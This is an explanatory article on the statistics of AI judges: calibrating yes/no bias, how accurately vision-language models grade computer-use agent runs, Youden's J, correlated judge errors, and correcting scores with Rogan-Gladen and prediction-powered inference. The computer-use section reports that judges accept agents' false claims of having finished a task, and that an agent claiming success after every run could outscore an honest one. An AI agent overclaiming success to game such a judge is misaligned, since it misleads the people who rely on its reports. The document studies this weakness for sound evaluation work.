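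Domain-context calibration, from Fei and colleagues, replaces "N/A" with random words from the dataset. It averages the probabilities over 20 random texts, each as long as the average item. For the tweets, this would raise the cut-off for "hate" to about 95%.

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) averages the model's probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled items, rather than artificial text, and uses that average as the reference. If the average probability of "yes" is 70%, an item gets a "yes" only if its own probability of "yes" is above 70%.

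Contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on AG News from 61% to 86% with four examples. Batch calibration raised the average accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S over 13 tasks from 66% to 74%. But with two labels, all three methods only move the cut-off, so they cannot help a model that gives right and wrong answers the same probabilities.

### When the corrections make things worse

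"N/A" is not always free of content. In the QNLI task, a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Zhou and colleagues found that contextual calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy on this task from 81% to 57%, and domain-context calibration lowered it to 66%. They suggest that when both the question and the sentence are "N/A", the model treats them as a match. The same problem could easily affect a judge that compares two answers, since "N/A" matches "N/A" and Yes is a sensible response. Correcting for that Yes as if it were bias would make the judge too strict.

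Fei and colleagues found a similar failure on three sets of tweets. When prompts had no worked examples, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 56 to 31, while domain-context calibration raised it to 66. Reif and Schwartz found that contextual calibration substantially increased label bias in models trained to follow instructions, and that domain-context calibration mostly did not help those models when the prompt had eight or more examples.

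Batch calibration has a different weakness. It lowered the accuracy of the larger PaLM 2-L by about three points on two datasets of paraphrases. For a rater, the more serious problem is that the reference depends on the quality of the answers in the batch. Suppose a judge gives right answers a Yes probability of 90% or 80%, equally often, and wrong answers 65% or 55%. It therefore accepts everything. Now apply batch calibration separately to two systems' answers:

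| | Truly right | Average Yes probability | Accepted after batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger system | 90% | 82.5% | 45% |
| Weaker system | 50% | 72.5% | 50% |

The stronger system's good answers raise its own cut-off above 80%, so half of them fail and it scores below the weaker system. Pooling equal numbers of answers from both systems would give a shared cut-off of 77.5% and the correct scores of 90% and 50%. Ahmad and colleagues recommend this family of corrections for judges but tested none of them. Anyone who tries batch calibration should use the same reference for every system they compare.

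Results on other tasks are mixed. Guo and Yuan applied the corrections to 45 cases in which a model gave nearly everything the same label. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Batch calibration restored balanced labels in all 45 but good accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the labels had the right proportions but were still mostly uninformative.

Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, had less success when they used language models to find faults in computer logs. Half of the log excerpts contained a fault, and the researchers counted a result as skewed if the model flagged fewer than 15% or more than 85% of them. Of 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, 11 were skewed without correction, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration. Batch calibration surprisingly failed even though the data were balanced, which can happen when a few very low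 probabilities pull the average below most of the others.

Changing the examples worked better. When Patel and colleagues gave the model the three most similar past incidents with their true labels, none of the eight combinations was skewed. Adding contextual calibration then skewed two of them. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that a model's preference can change with the examples in its prompt, so a single fixed reference may not suit every item.

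Reif and Schwartz's alternative, leave-one-out calibration, removes one worked example at a time, has the model label it using the rest, and averages the resulting probabilities with equal weight for each true label. With eight or more examples, this reduced bias more than contextual or domain-context calibration, though considerable bias remained. With only four, as in the video judge's prompt, it was often no better than the best of the other methods.

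### What goes into a "yes"

A clear bias toward one answer can have several explanations. A forum post, *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, describes a small Llama 2 model that labelled movie reviews as "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It labelled all the positive reviews correctly but only 15% of the negative ones, which looked like a bias toward positive answers. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the letters, the model chose "(B) Negative" more often, which suggested a bias toward the last option. But it still chose (B) more often when (B) was listed first, so the cause was the letter itself.

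Changing the letters to P and N raised accuracy to 96% on negative reviews and lowered it to 75% on positive ones. This left a smaller accuracy gap in the opposite direction, though the post treats the change as removing the bias. Half the reviews were positive, so the share labelled positive fell from 92.5% to 39.5%.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) develops a more complete version of this test. It separates four things that can produce a "yes": the model's stance on the matter, the position of "yes" among the printed options, the word itself, and a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

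The basic step is to ask about the same action in opposite ways, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model sides with the action when that takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no". Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

response bias = p₊ − p₋.

Suppose a model answers yes to "approve" 80% of the time and to "oppose" 60% of the time. It sides with the action 80% of the time on the first question and 40% on the second, so on scales from −1 to 1, its stance is +0.2 and its response bias is +0.4.

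Asking each question twice, once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first, divides the bias further. If the bias is 0.4 with "yes" first and 0.2 with "no" first, half the difference, 0.1, is due to position, and half the sum, 0.3, follows "yes" wherever it appears. To separate bias toward the word "yes" from bias toward affirming, Huang replaces "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varies which label is affirmative and which comes first. Any remaining bias toward the affirmative option is verdict attachment.

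Huang used 20 moral dilemmas to test ten recent models in 23 configurations, and each configuration had at least one measurable bias. Two of them show why the separation matters:

| Without reasoning | Response bias, "yes" first | Due to position | Due to the word | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

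Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no" and the last option, but had no clear preference for rejecting what a question proposed. Luna would pass a test that only reversed the question, yet with neutral labels it had the largest verdict attachment of any model. A preference for the word "no" may have hidden this attachment in the yes/no test. More reasoning reduced Luna's verdict attachment to +0.22 but left its overall response bias almost unchanged.

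Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words, and a separate model recorded which action they had chosen. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the responses. The results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings of the same actions on numerical scales.

These were moral questions, so the sizes of the biases may not carry over to grading. But the same method could help show whether the video judge's extra acceptances come from repeating the word "Yes" or from a greater tendency to accept answers. The prompt would use neutral letters instead of Yes and No, with the letters' meanings swapped in half the runs.

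## Computer-use agents: raters with equal accuracy and different success rates

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. Developers increasingly measure how often an agent completes its tasks by giving a record of each run to a vision-language model, which reads text and images, and counting its "success" verdicts. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such judges on 1,019 human-labelled runs. Some were equally accurate but reported very different success rates.

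### How people labelled the runs

Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models carried out tasks on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, in up to 100 steps. Six graduate students in computer science labelled the runs, with three students per run. They read the whole record, including all screenshots, actions and written reasoning. If an agent gave a correct answer without finding or checking it on the computer, the run counted as a failure. The judges' instructions contain the same rule.

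The three annotators agreed on 75% of the 1,128 runs they labelled. Two senior reviewers examined the other 282 together. Removing 109 runs with quality problems left 440 successes and 579 failures, a true success rate of 43.2%.

Each judge received the task, the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots. Success recall is the share of truly successful runs that a judge accepts, and failure recall is the share of truly failed runs that it rejects. If "success" is the positive class, these are sensitivity and specificity.

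### From two recalls to a success rate

Sun and colleagues do not list the success rate that each judge would report, but it follows from the two recalls. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

1. Its success recall is 87.3%, so it accepts 384 of the 440 successes and wrongly rejects 56.
2. Its failure recall is 87.0%, so it rejects 504 of the 579 failures and wrongly accepts 75.
3. It therefore accepts 384 + 75 = 459 of the 1,019 runs, or 45.0%.

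Google's Gemini-3-Flash accepts 542 runs (53.2%), of which 425 are successes and 117 are failures. GPT-5.4 makes 131 errors and Gemini-3-Flash makes 132, but only GPT-5.4's errors mostly cancel out in the total. A developer who switched from GPT-5.4 to Gemini-3-Flash would see the measured success rate rise by eight points on the same runs.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Reported success rate (true rate 43.2%) |
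|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 39 | 64 | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 56 | 75 | 45.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87.0% | 15 | 117 | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.2% | 77 | 74 | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 119 | 45 | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 1 | 311 | 73.6% |

Of the 27 judges, 24 would overestimate the success rate, and the median estimate across all 27 would be 53%. GPT-5.4-mini's estimate is closest to the true rate, although twelve other judges classify individual runs more accurately. These figures may be off by a few tenths of a point for some judges because the recalls exclude the rare runs that a judge failed to score.

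### The hard subset

Sun and colleagues also selected 284 hard cases, mostly runs on which the annotators had disagreed. They chose the cases so that about 70% were failures, to expose judges that accept too many runs. The published rates imply 86 successes and 198 failures, a true success rate of 30.3%.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted (of 86) | Failures accepted (of 198) | Reported success rate |
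|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fail" | 69.7% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 60 | 60 | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.0% | 54 | 73 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 26 | 45 | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 57.0% | 74 | 110 | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1% | 85 | 195 | 99% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, with 86 errors, but a program that always outputs "fail" would make the same number. The judges' average accuracy was 52%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 were again equally accurate, but one reported too many successes and the other too few. Of the six judges, GPT-5.2 came closest to the true number of successes, even though it recognized fewer than a third of the successful runs.

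Two things changed between the full set and the hard subset: the runs became harder, and the share of failures rose. The effect of the second change can be calculated on its own by keeping each judge's recalls from the full set and varying only the true success rate:

| True success rate | GPT-5.4: accuracy | GPT-5.4: reports | Gemini-3-Flash: accuracy | Gemini-3-Flash: reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
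| 10% | 87% | 20% | 81% | 28% |
| 43% | 87% | 45% | 87% | 53% |
| 70% | 87% | 65% | 92% | 74% |
| 90% | 87% | 80% | 95% | 89% |

As successes become more common, GPT-5.4's accuracy stays the same because its two recalls are nearly equal, but its distribution gap goes from +10 points to −10. Gemini-3-Flash becomes more accurate because it recognizes successes much better than failures. Its estimate of the success rate is off by only one point for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, so the more lenient judge is the better choice for measuring a very good agent, though it is the worse choice for a poor one.

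If the hard subset differed only in its mix of successes and failures, and not in difficulty, Gemini-3-Flash would be 85% accurate and the success rate based on its labels would be 43%. Its actual accuracy was 57%, and the success rate based on its labels was 65%. Most of the decline in accuracy therefore comes from the difficulty of the runs.

### Why judges accept failed runs

Sun and colleagues used a vision-language model to sort the judges' errors by type, and people checked the results. In about two thirds of the errors, a judge accepted a task that the agent had not finished. In one example, an agent was supposed to run a command that shows the state of a code repository. The command never appeared on the screen, but judges accepted the agent's own account that it had completed the task.

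The paper says this is the leading error of every judge, accounting for at least 48% of each judge's mistakes. That cannot be true of GPT-5.2, which wrongly accepted 45 runs and wrongly rejected 119. Across all 27 judges, however, the published recalls imply about 4.5 wrong acceptances for each wrong rejection, which is higher than the three-to-one ratio the paper reports.

To find out what the judges rely on, Sun and colleagues removed parts of the input and ran twelve judges again:

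- Without the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average.
- Without the reasoning but with the actions, 11.6% changed and accuracy fell by 1.8 points.
- With a different choice of screenshots, 5% to 7% changed and accuracy barely moved.

For comparison, rerunning a judge on the same input with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. The judges were also worse at catching failures recognizable only from the screen, such as a misread number, than at catching bad plans, which are visible in the text.

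Sun and colleagues conclude that judges are lenient because they trust the agent's own account of the run. The evidence shows that judges rely heavily on the text, but it does not fully establish why they are lenient. The text includes a list of actions, which is legitimate evidence, especially when the judge sees only the last five screenshots of a long run. Removing only the reasoning, which contains most of the agent's account, had a much smaller effect, and the paper does not report whether it made judges reject more failed runs. A more direct test would change only the closing message of a failed run, so that the agent either claims success or reports failure, and compare the verdicts.

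The judges' instructions already include a warning that the action history "may incorrectly claim success or failure", so a general warning is evidently not enough. Sun and colleagues suggest telling judges explicitly to verify completion, but did not test this.

Training a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, made it a less lenient judge. The training used about 97,000 examples on which several strong judges had agreed, and then about 3,000 cases that mostly involved false claims of success. The model's failure recall rose from 60% to 86%, while its success recall fell from 99% to 87%. The success rate it would report fell from 65% to 45%, close to the true 43%. The second stage mainly made the judge stricter, without making it much better at telling successes from failures.

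### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, contains the same information as Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed for diagnostic tests in 1950:

J = success recall + failure recall − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

A judge that always says "fail" has a recall of 0% on successful runs and 100% on failed runs, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and its J is 0, whatever the proportion of successful runs. On the hard subset, Claude Opus 4.8 has the same accuracy as this judge, but its balanced accuracy is 69.7% and its J is 0.39.

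The formula for the measured share explains why a judge multiplies the true difference between two agents by J. Let s be the judge's success recall, f its failure recall, and p₁ and p₂ the agents' true success rates. The judge reports

s × p₁ + (1 − f) × (1 − p₁) for the first agent, and

s × p₂ + (1 − f) × (1 − p₂) for the second.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

s × (p₁ − p₂) − (1 − f) × (p₁ − p₂) = (s + f − 1) × (p₁ − p₂) = J × (p₁ − p₂).

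The table applies this to two imaginary agents with true success rates of 30% and 50%, using each judge's recalls on the full set:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | J | Reports for the 30% agent | Reports for the 50% agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 0.80 | 35% | 51% | 16 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 88.2% | 0.76 | 43% | 58% | 15 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 0.74 | 35% | 50% | 15 points |
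| GPT-5.2 | 82.6% | 0.65 | 27% | 40% | 13 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 73.0% | 0.46 | 68% | 77% | 9 points |

### Should J decide which judge to use?

Collot and colleagues argue for choosing judges by J or balanced accuracy mainly because of this shrinkage. They add that neither measure depends on which class is called positive.

They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges to rank five systems. Balanced accuracy picked the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1, which ignores true negatives. But they drew each judge's error rates at random from 0% to 100%, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. The results may not carry over to a choice among a few reasonably good judges.

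J has several other limits, the most important of which, for anyone who counts verdicts, is that it does not reflect the direction of errors. J is slightly higher for Gemini-3-Flash than for GPT-5.4, although the success rate from Gemini-3-Flash's verdicts is ten points too high and the rate from GPT-5.4's is off by two points. A judge that is better for comparing systems can therefore be worse for publishing a raw rate, as with Collot and colleagues' two judges of policy violations.

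A second number can supply the direction. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, imagine that a judge knows the right verdict for some share of items and guesses on the rest. That share works out to be exactly J. The other number, which they call leniency bias, is the probability that a guess is "correct":

leniency = (1 − f) / (1 − J).

This is the same as the balancing prevalence, the true rate at which a classifier's errors cancel. The two numbers together give the distribution gap:

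reported rate − true rate = (1 − J) × (leniency − true rate).

Gemini-3-Flash has a leniency of 0.86, so its gap on the full set is 0.24 × (0.86 − 0.43), or 10 points. GPT-5.4's leniency is 0.50 and GPT-5.2's is 0.22. If leniency were published beside J, readers could tell whether a score is likely to be too high or too low.

Even for comparing systems, the judge with the highest J is not always best, because some judges' results vary more by chance. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, Judge A finds 25% of the positives and wrongly flags 2.5% of the negatives, for a J of 0.225. Judge B finds 20% and never flags a negative, for a J of 0.20. They prefer Judge A. But suppose two systems have true rates of 20% and 30%, and each gives 1,000 answers. Judge A would report about 7.0% and 9.3% on average, and Judge B 4% and 6%. The difference is slightly larger with Judge A, but its standard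 error is 1.22 points, compared with 0.97 for Judge B. Judge B is therefore more likely to detect the difference, which is 2.1 standard errors with Judge B and 1.8 with Judge A.

In some uses, one kind of error is also much more harmful than the other. Developers often train agents on runs that a judge has accepted, so a false success trains the agent to repeat a failure. Among the runs that GPT-5.2 accepts, 12% are failures, compared with 14% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 22% for Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-5.2 would therefore supply the cleanest training examples of the three despite having the lowest J, but it would also discard more than a quarter of the real successes. A safety team looking for rule violations may instead want a judge that misses almost none, even if it raises many false alarms.

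A judge's J depends on what it is judging. Claude Opus 4.8's J falls from 0.80 on the full set to 0.39 on the hard subset, where a true 20-point difference in success rates would appear as about 8 points. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that the argument for J assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every system compared. That assumption is doubtful for computer-use agents. If judges believe what agents write, an agent that claims success after every run could get a higher score than an equally good agent that admits its failures.

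### Leniency in earlier studies

Thakur and colleagues looked for leniency in a much simpler task. Nine language models answered 400 trivia questions, and eleven models, including some of those nine, graded the answers against a list of accepted ones. Human graders agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so there was little doubt about the true labels.

On average over the nine models, ten of the eleven judges gave higher scores than people did. GPT-4 Turbo's scores were about one point too low. The least accurate scores came from small models. Llama 2 7B's were 15 points too high and Llama 3 8B's were 13 points too high, even though Llama 3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of the answers.

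Ten of the paper's eleven leniency estimates are above 0.5. JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for judging, has an estimate of 0.19, which would make it very strict. That estimate is probably wrong, because JudgeLM gave higher scores than people did to eight of the nine models.

The difference between models' scores also shrinks, as expected from J. People marked 62.5% of the weakest Llama 2 base model's answers correct and 91.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's, a difference of 29 points. Llama 3 8B marked 76% and 97.25% correct, a difference of about 21 points.

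Good rankings did not require accurate scores. A simple program that checked whether an answer contained one of the accepted strings gave scores 15 points too low on average. Its ranking of the nine models still correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4 Turbo's ranking. The program was consistently strict, so it lowered every model's score and hardly changed their order.

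The judges' mistakes resemble those in the agent runs. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of answers that were partly specified, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI". Accepting incomplete work seems to be a common weakness of AI judges, although these judges are now old.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder task with more recent models. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same fourteen judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

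Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias", and it is easy to miss when most items are valid. On this data, a judge with recalls of exactly 96% and 25% would be 91% accurate and would label 94.4% of the feedback valid, only two points above the true share.

Such a judge would understate the difference between models. According to the human labels, 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's feedback was valid and 86.5% of GPT-4's, a difference of about nine points. Because the judge's J is 0.21, it would show a difference of about two points.

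Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its J of 0.37 is much higher, so it would be better for comparing models. But its estimate of the share of valid feedback would be about 81%, more than 11 points too low. Strictness can therefore distort a score more than leniency does when most items are good. The largest error by any single judge in the study was also an underestimate, 75.2% for a model whose true rate was 92.8%. Missing verdicts may have contributed, since the judges failed to return a usable label for almost 10% of items.

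### Why voting barely helps

On the agent runs, a majority vote among the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, at several times the cost. On 99% of the runs, at least one of the 27 judges was right, but voting does not identify which one.

Voting works well when judges make errors independently, because a majority is then unlikely to be wrong about the same item. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far AI judges' errors are from being independent. Nine models from seven families decided how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The true label for each pair was the majority choice of 100 people.

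If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their average error rate varies as much by chance as that of

k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

independent judges. Here ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single judge was 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the vote was less accurate than the best judge, by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

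Better judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. The three therefore provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled this effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges, so the effective number does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

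Asking the same judge repeatedly is even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

When judges are lenient, a majority vote can also be more lenient than any one of them, even if their errors are independent. Suppose three independent judges each accept 75% of invalid feedback. The chance that at least two of them accept a given invalid item is 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³, or 84%. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the fourteen judges rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback.

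The researchers got better results when the panel rejected any piece of feedback that at least four of the fourteen judges called invalid. This raised the share of invalid feedback rejected to 31%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The largest error in any model's score fell to 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote after the researchers had repaired many of the missing verdicts. They needed human labels to choose the threshold of four, and a different task might need another threshold. No voting rule could have caught all the invalid feedback, because every judge had missed more than a quarter of it.

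Correlated errors also make scores look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, to compare good answers with bad ones on samples of 100 pairs. In one category of questions, 79% of the samples showed a statistically significant difference when they treated all 1,000 votes as separate observations, but 52% did when they counted each pair only once. A researcher who uses a panel should therefore calculate the margin of error from the number of items.

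## Exam answers in MMLU-Pro: correcting a score for the rater's errors

A lenient judge can add ten or more points to a success rate, as the tests with computer-use agents showed. Researchers can often correct such a score without changing the rater. They measure the rater's errors on a validation sample of human-labelled items, then use a formula to remove the expected effect of those errors from the score.

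### The Rogan-Gladen formula

With J for sensitivity + specificity − 1, the formula for the measured share becomes

measured share = J × true share + (1 − specificity).

Solving it for the true share gives

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Machine learning researchers call it "adjusted classify and count", or adjusted count.

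The example rater from Lee and colleagues has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so J is 0.6. It marks 60% of answers correct for a system that is right half the time, and the formula corrects this to (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 50%. The raw score is accurate only when the true accuracy is 75%, this rater's balancing prevalence, because the rater then wrongly accepts 7.5% of all answers and wrongly rejects another 7.5%.

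The formula can produce impossible results. This rater accepts 30% of wrong answers, so it should accept at least 30% of any set. If it happens to accept only 27% of a small test set, the formula gives −5%, which users normally replace with zero. With more than two labels, the same reasoning gives one linear equation per label, using the error rates from the whole confusion table.

### The margin of error

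A corrected score is uncertain for two reasons: the test answers are a sample, and so are the labelled answers that supply the sensitivity and specificity. Let m be the measured share among n test answers, p the corrected share, s the sensitivity and f the specificity. If the validation sample has n₁ right answers and n₀ wrong ones, the standard error is approximately

√[m(1 − m)/n + p² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/n₀] / J.

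With 1,000 test answers and a validation sample of 100 right and 100 wrong ones, the standard error in the example is √0.00099 / 0.6, or 5.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The raw score's interval is much narrower, from 57% to 63%, but it excludes the true value of 50%. Grading an unlimited number of test answers would only reduce the corrected score's margin of error from 10.3 points to 8.9, because the validation sample causes most of the uncertainty.

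Lee and colleagues add slight adjustments for small samples. In 10,000 simulated evaluations with this rater, their interval contained the true share about 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried. The raw score's interval almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies.

They also show how to divide a validation sample of fixed size between wrong and right answers. If the rater accepts 36% of the answers, the corrected share of right answers is 10%, so most answers are wrong and the specificity matters far more than the sensitivity. For a validation sample of 200, their rule then gives about 151 wrong and 49 right answers. With unlimited test answers, this split reduces the margin from 13.5 points to 11. In practice, a team would first label a small pilot sample to get rough error rates.

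### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the distribution gap directly, without estimating the rater's error rates. Suppose people accept 100 of 200 randomly chosen answers and the rater accepts 120 of the same 200, a gap of +10 points. If the rater then accepts 63% of 1,000 other answers from the same system, subtracting the gap gives a PPI estimate of 53%.

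A later version, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the rater. Fiedler shows that the Rogan-Gladen formula is closely related to it. When the methods share a validation sample, all of them have the form

estimate = people's share in the validation sample + λ × (rater's share in the test set − rater's share in the validation sample),

and differ only in the number λ. In the example, the rater accepted three points more of the test answers than of the validation answers:

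| Method | λ | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 0.52 | 51.6% | ±5.7 points |
| PPI | 1 | 53% | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 55% | ±10.3 points |

PPI++ sets λ to the value that makes the margin smallest. For yes/no labels, this is the share of right answers among those the rater accepts, minus the share among those it rejects. The difference is reduced slightly when the test set is not much larger than the validation sample. Here 75% of accepted answers and 12.5% of rejected ones are right, so λ is 0.625 × 1,000 / 1,200, or 0.52. If the rater were useless, the two shares would be equal, λ would be zero, and PPI++ would use only the human labels.

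The best λ cannot exceed 1, because it is a difference between two shares. Rogan-Gladen uses 1/J, which is above 1 for any imperfect rater, so it adjusts too much for small differences between the samples. In this example, its margin of error is wider than the margin from averaging the 200 human labels and ignoring the rater's verdicts.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order holds generally for large samples. PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the rater is perfect, and PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI. For yes/no labels in large samples, no method that uses only these data is more precise than PPI++. Maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values of the true share and error rates that best fit all the labels together, is equally precise.

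### What each method assumes

Rogan-Gladen has one important advantage, which is that the validation sample need not have the same share of right answers as the test set. Suppose a team labelled answers from an old system that was right 30% of the time, and now wants to score a new one that is right 50% of the time. The rater keeps its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 70%, so it accepts 48% of the old answers and 60% of the new ones. With large samples, the methods give:

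| Method | What must be the same in both samples | Estimate (true share 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | Share of right answers | 30% |
| PPI++ | Share of right answers among accepted and among rejected ones | 36% |
| PPI | Distribution gap | 42% |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 50% |

Lee and colleagues found the same in a simulation. They kept the true share in the test set at 50% and varied it from 25% to 75% in the validation sample, and only Rogan-Gladen stayed accurate.

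Their simulation held the rater's error rates fixed, but those rates may change when the system does. A new system's mistakes might be more convincing than the old one's, which would lower the rater's specificity. PPI++ is the better choice for estimating a single score when a team has a fresh random sample of that system's answers. Rogan-Gladen lets a team reuse old labels, but only if the rater's error rates are the same for the new system.

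### Tests on human preferences

Both groups also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The true label is the person's choice, and the score is a model's win rate.

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the comparisons as the validation sample. They found that the raw win rates of six older models were clearly biased and the corrected win rates were nearly unbiased. The 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

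Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Claude Opus 4's win rates against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In three of the six combinations, the raw score's 90% interval never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. The Rogan-Gladen interval always did, but it was 76 to 96 points wide, so it ruled out little of the possible range from 0% to 100%. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as intended.

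Even that result is less favourable to the judges than it looks. Each validation sample had only 41 to 49 comparisons, and by the usual formula, these human labels alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing. Their J was between 0.14 and 0.46, which means their verdicts contained little information for any method to use.

Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than using the same number of human labels directly, assuming an unlimited supply of judged answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even in the most favourable case, where the system is right half the time. If both are 90%, the correction is more precise when the true share of correct answers is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though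 Claude Opus 4.6 was close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between models' answers.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) present a newer method for getting more out of a small validation sample in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They use maximum likelihood but restrict the error rates to a plausible range estimated from the human labels. This adds some bias but reduces random variation. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also estimated separate error rates for verdicts of different confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

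### How many human labels a rater can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out the most that any unbiased correction can gain from a rater's verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels, unlimited verdicts make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. For the rater with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and a system that is right half the time, ρ² is 0.375, so the limit is 1.6. With this rater's help, 200 human labels can be as informative as 320, however many answers it grades.

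Their main result concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This limit applies, for example, when a judge that is 88% accurate grades a model that is right 90% of the time.

Dorner and colleagues' proof is long, but there is a short argument for any judge with a positive J:

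1. A judge that accepted everything would be accurate as often as the model is right. A judge that is no more accurate than this must wrongly reject at least as many right answers as it correctly rejects wrong ones.
2. So at most half of the answers it rejects are really wrong.
3. For two yes/no variables, ρ² is the product of two numbers. One is J. The other is the share of wrong answers among the rejected ones minus their share among the accepted ones.
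4. J is at most 1 and the other number is at most one half, so ρ² is at most one half.

In Dorner and colleagues' tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, the possible saving was often far below a factor of two, and it reached a factor of two only when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades. A judge can save more when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts also helps somewhat.

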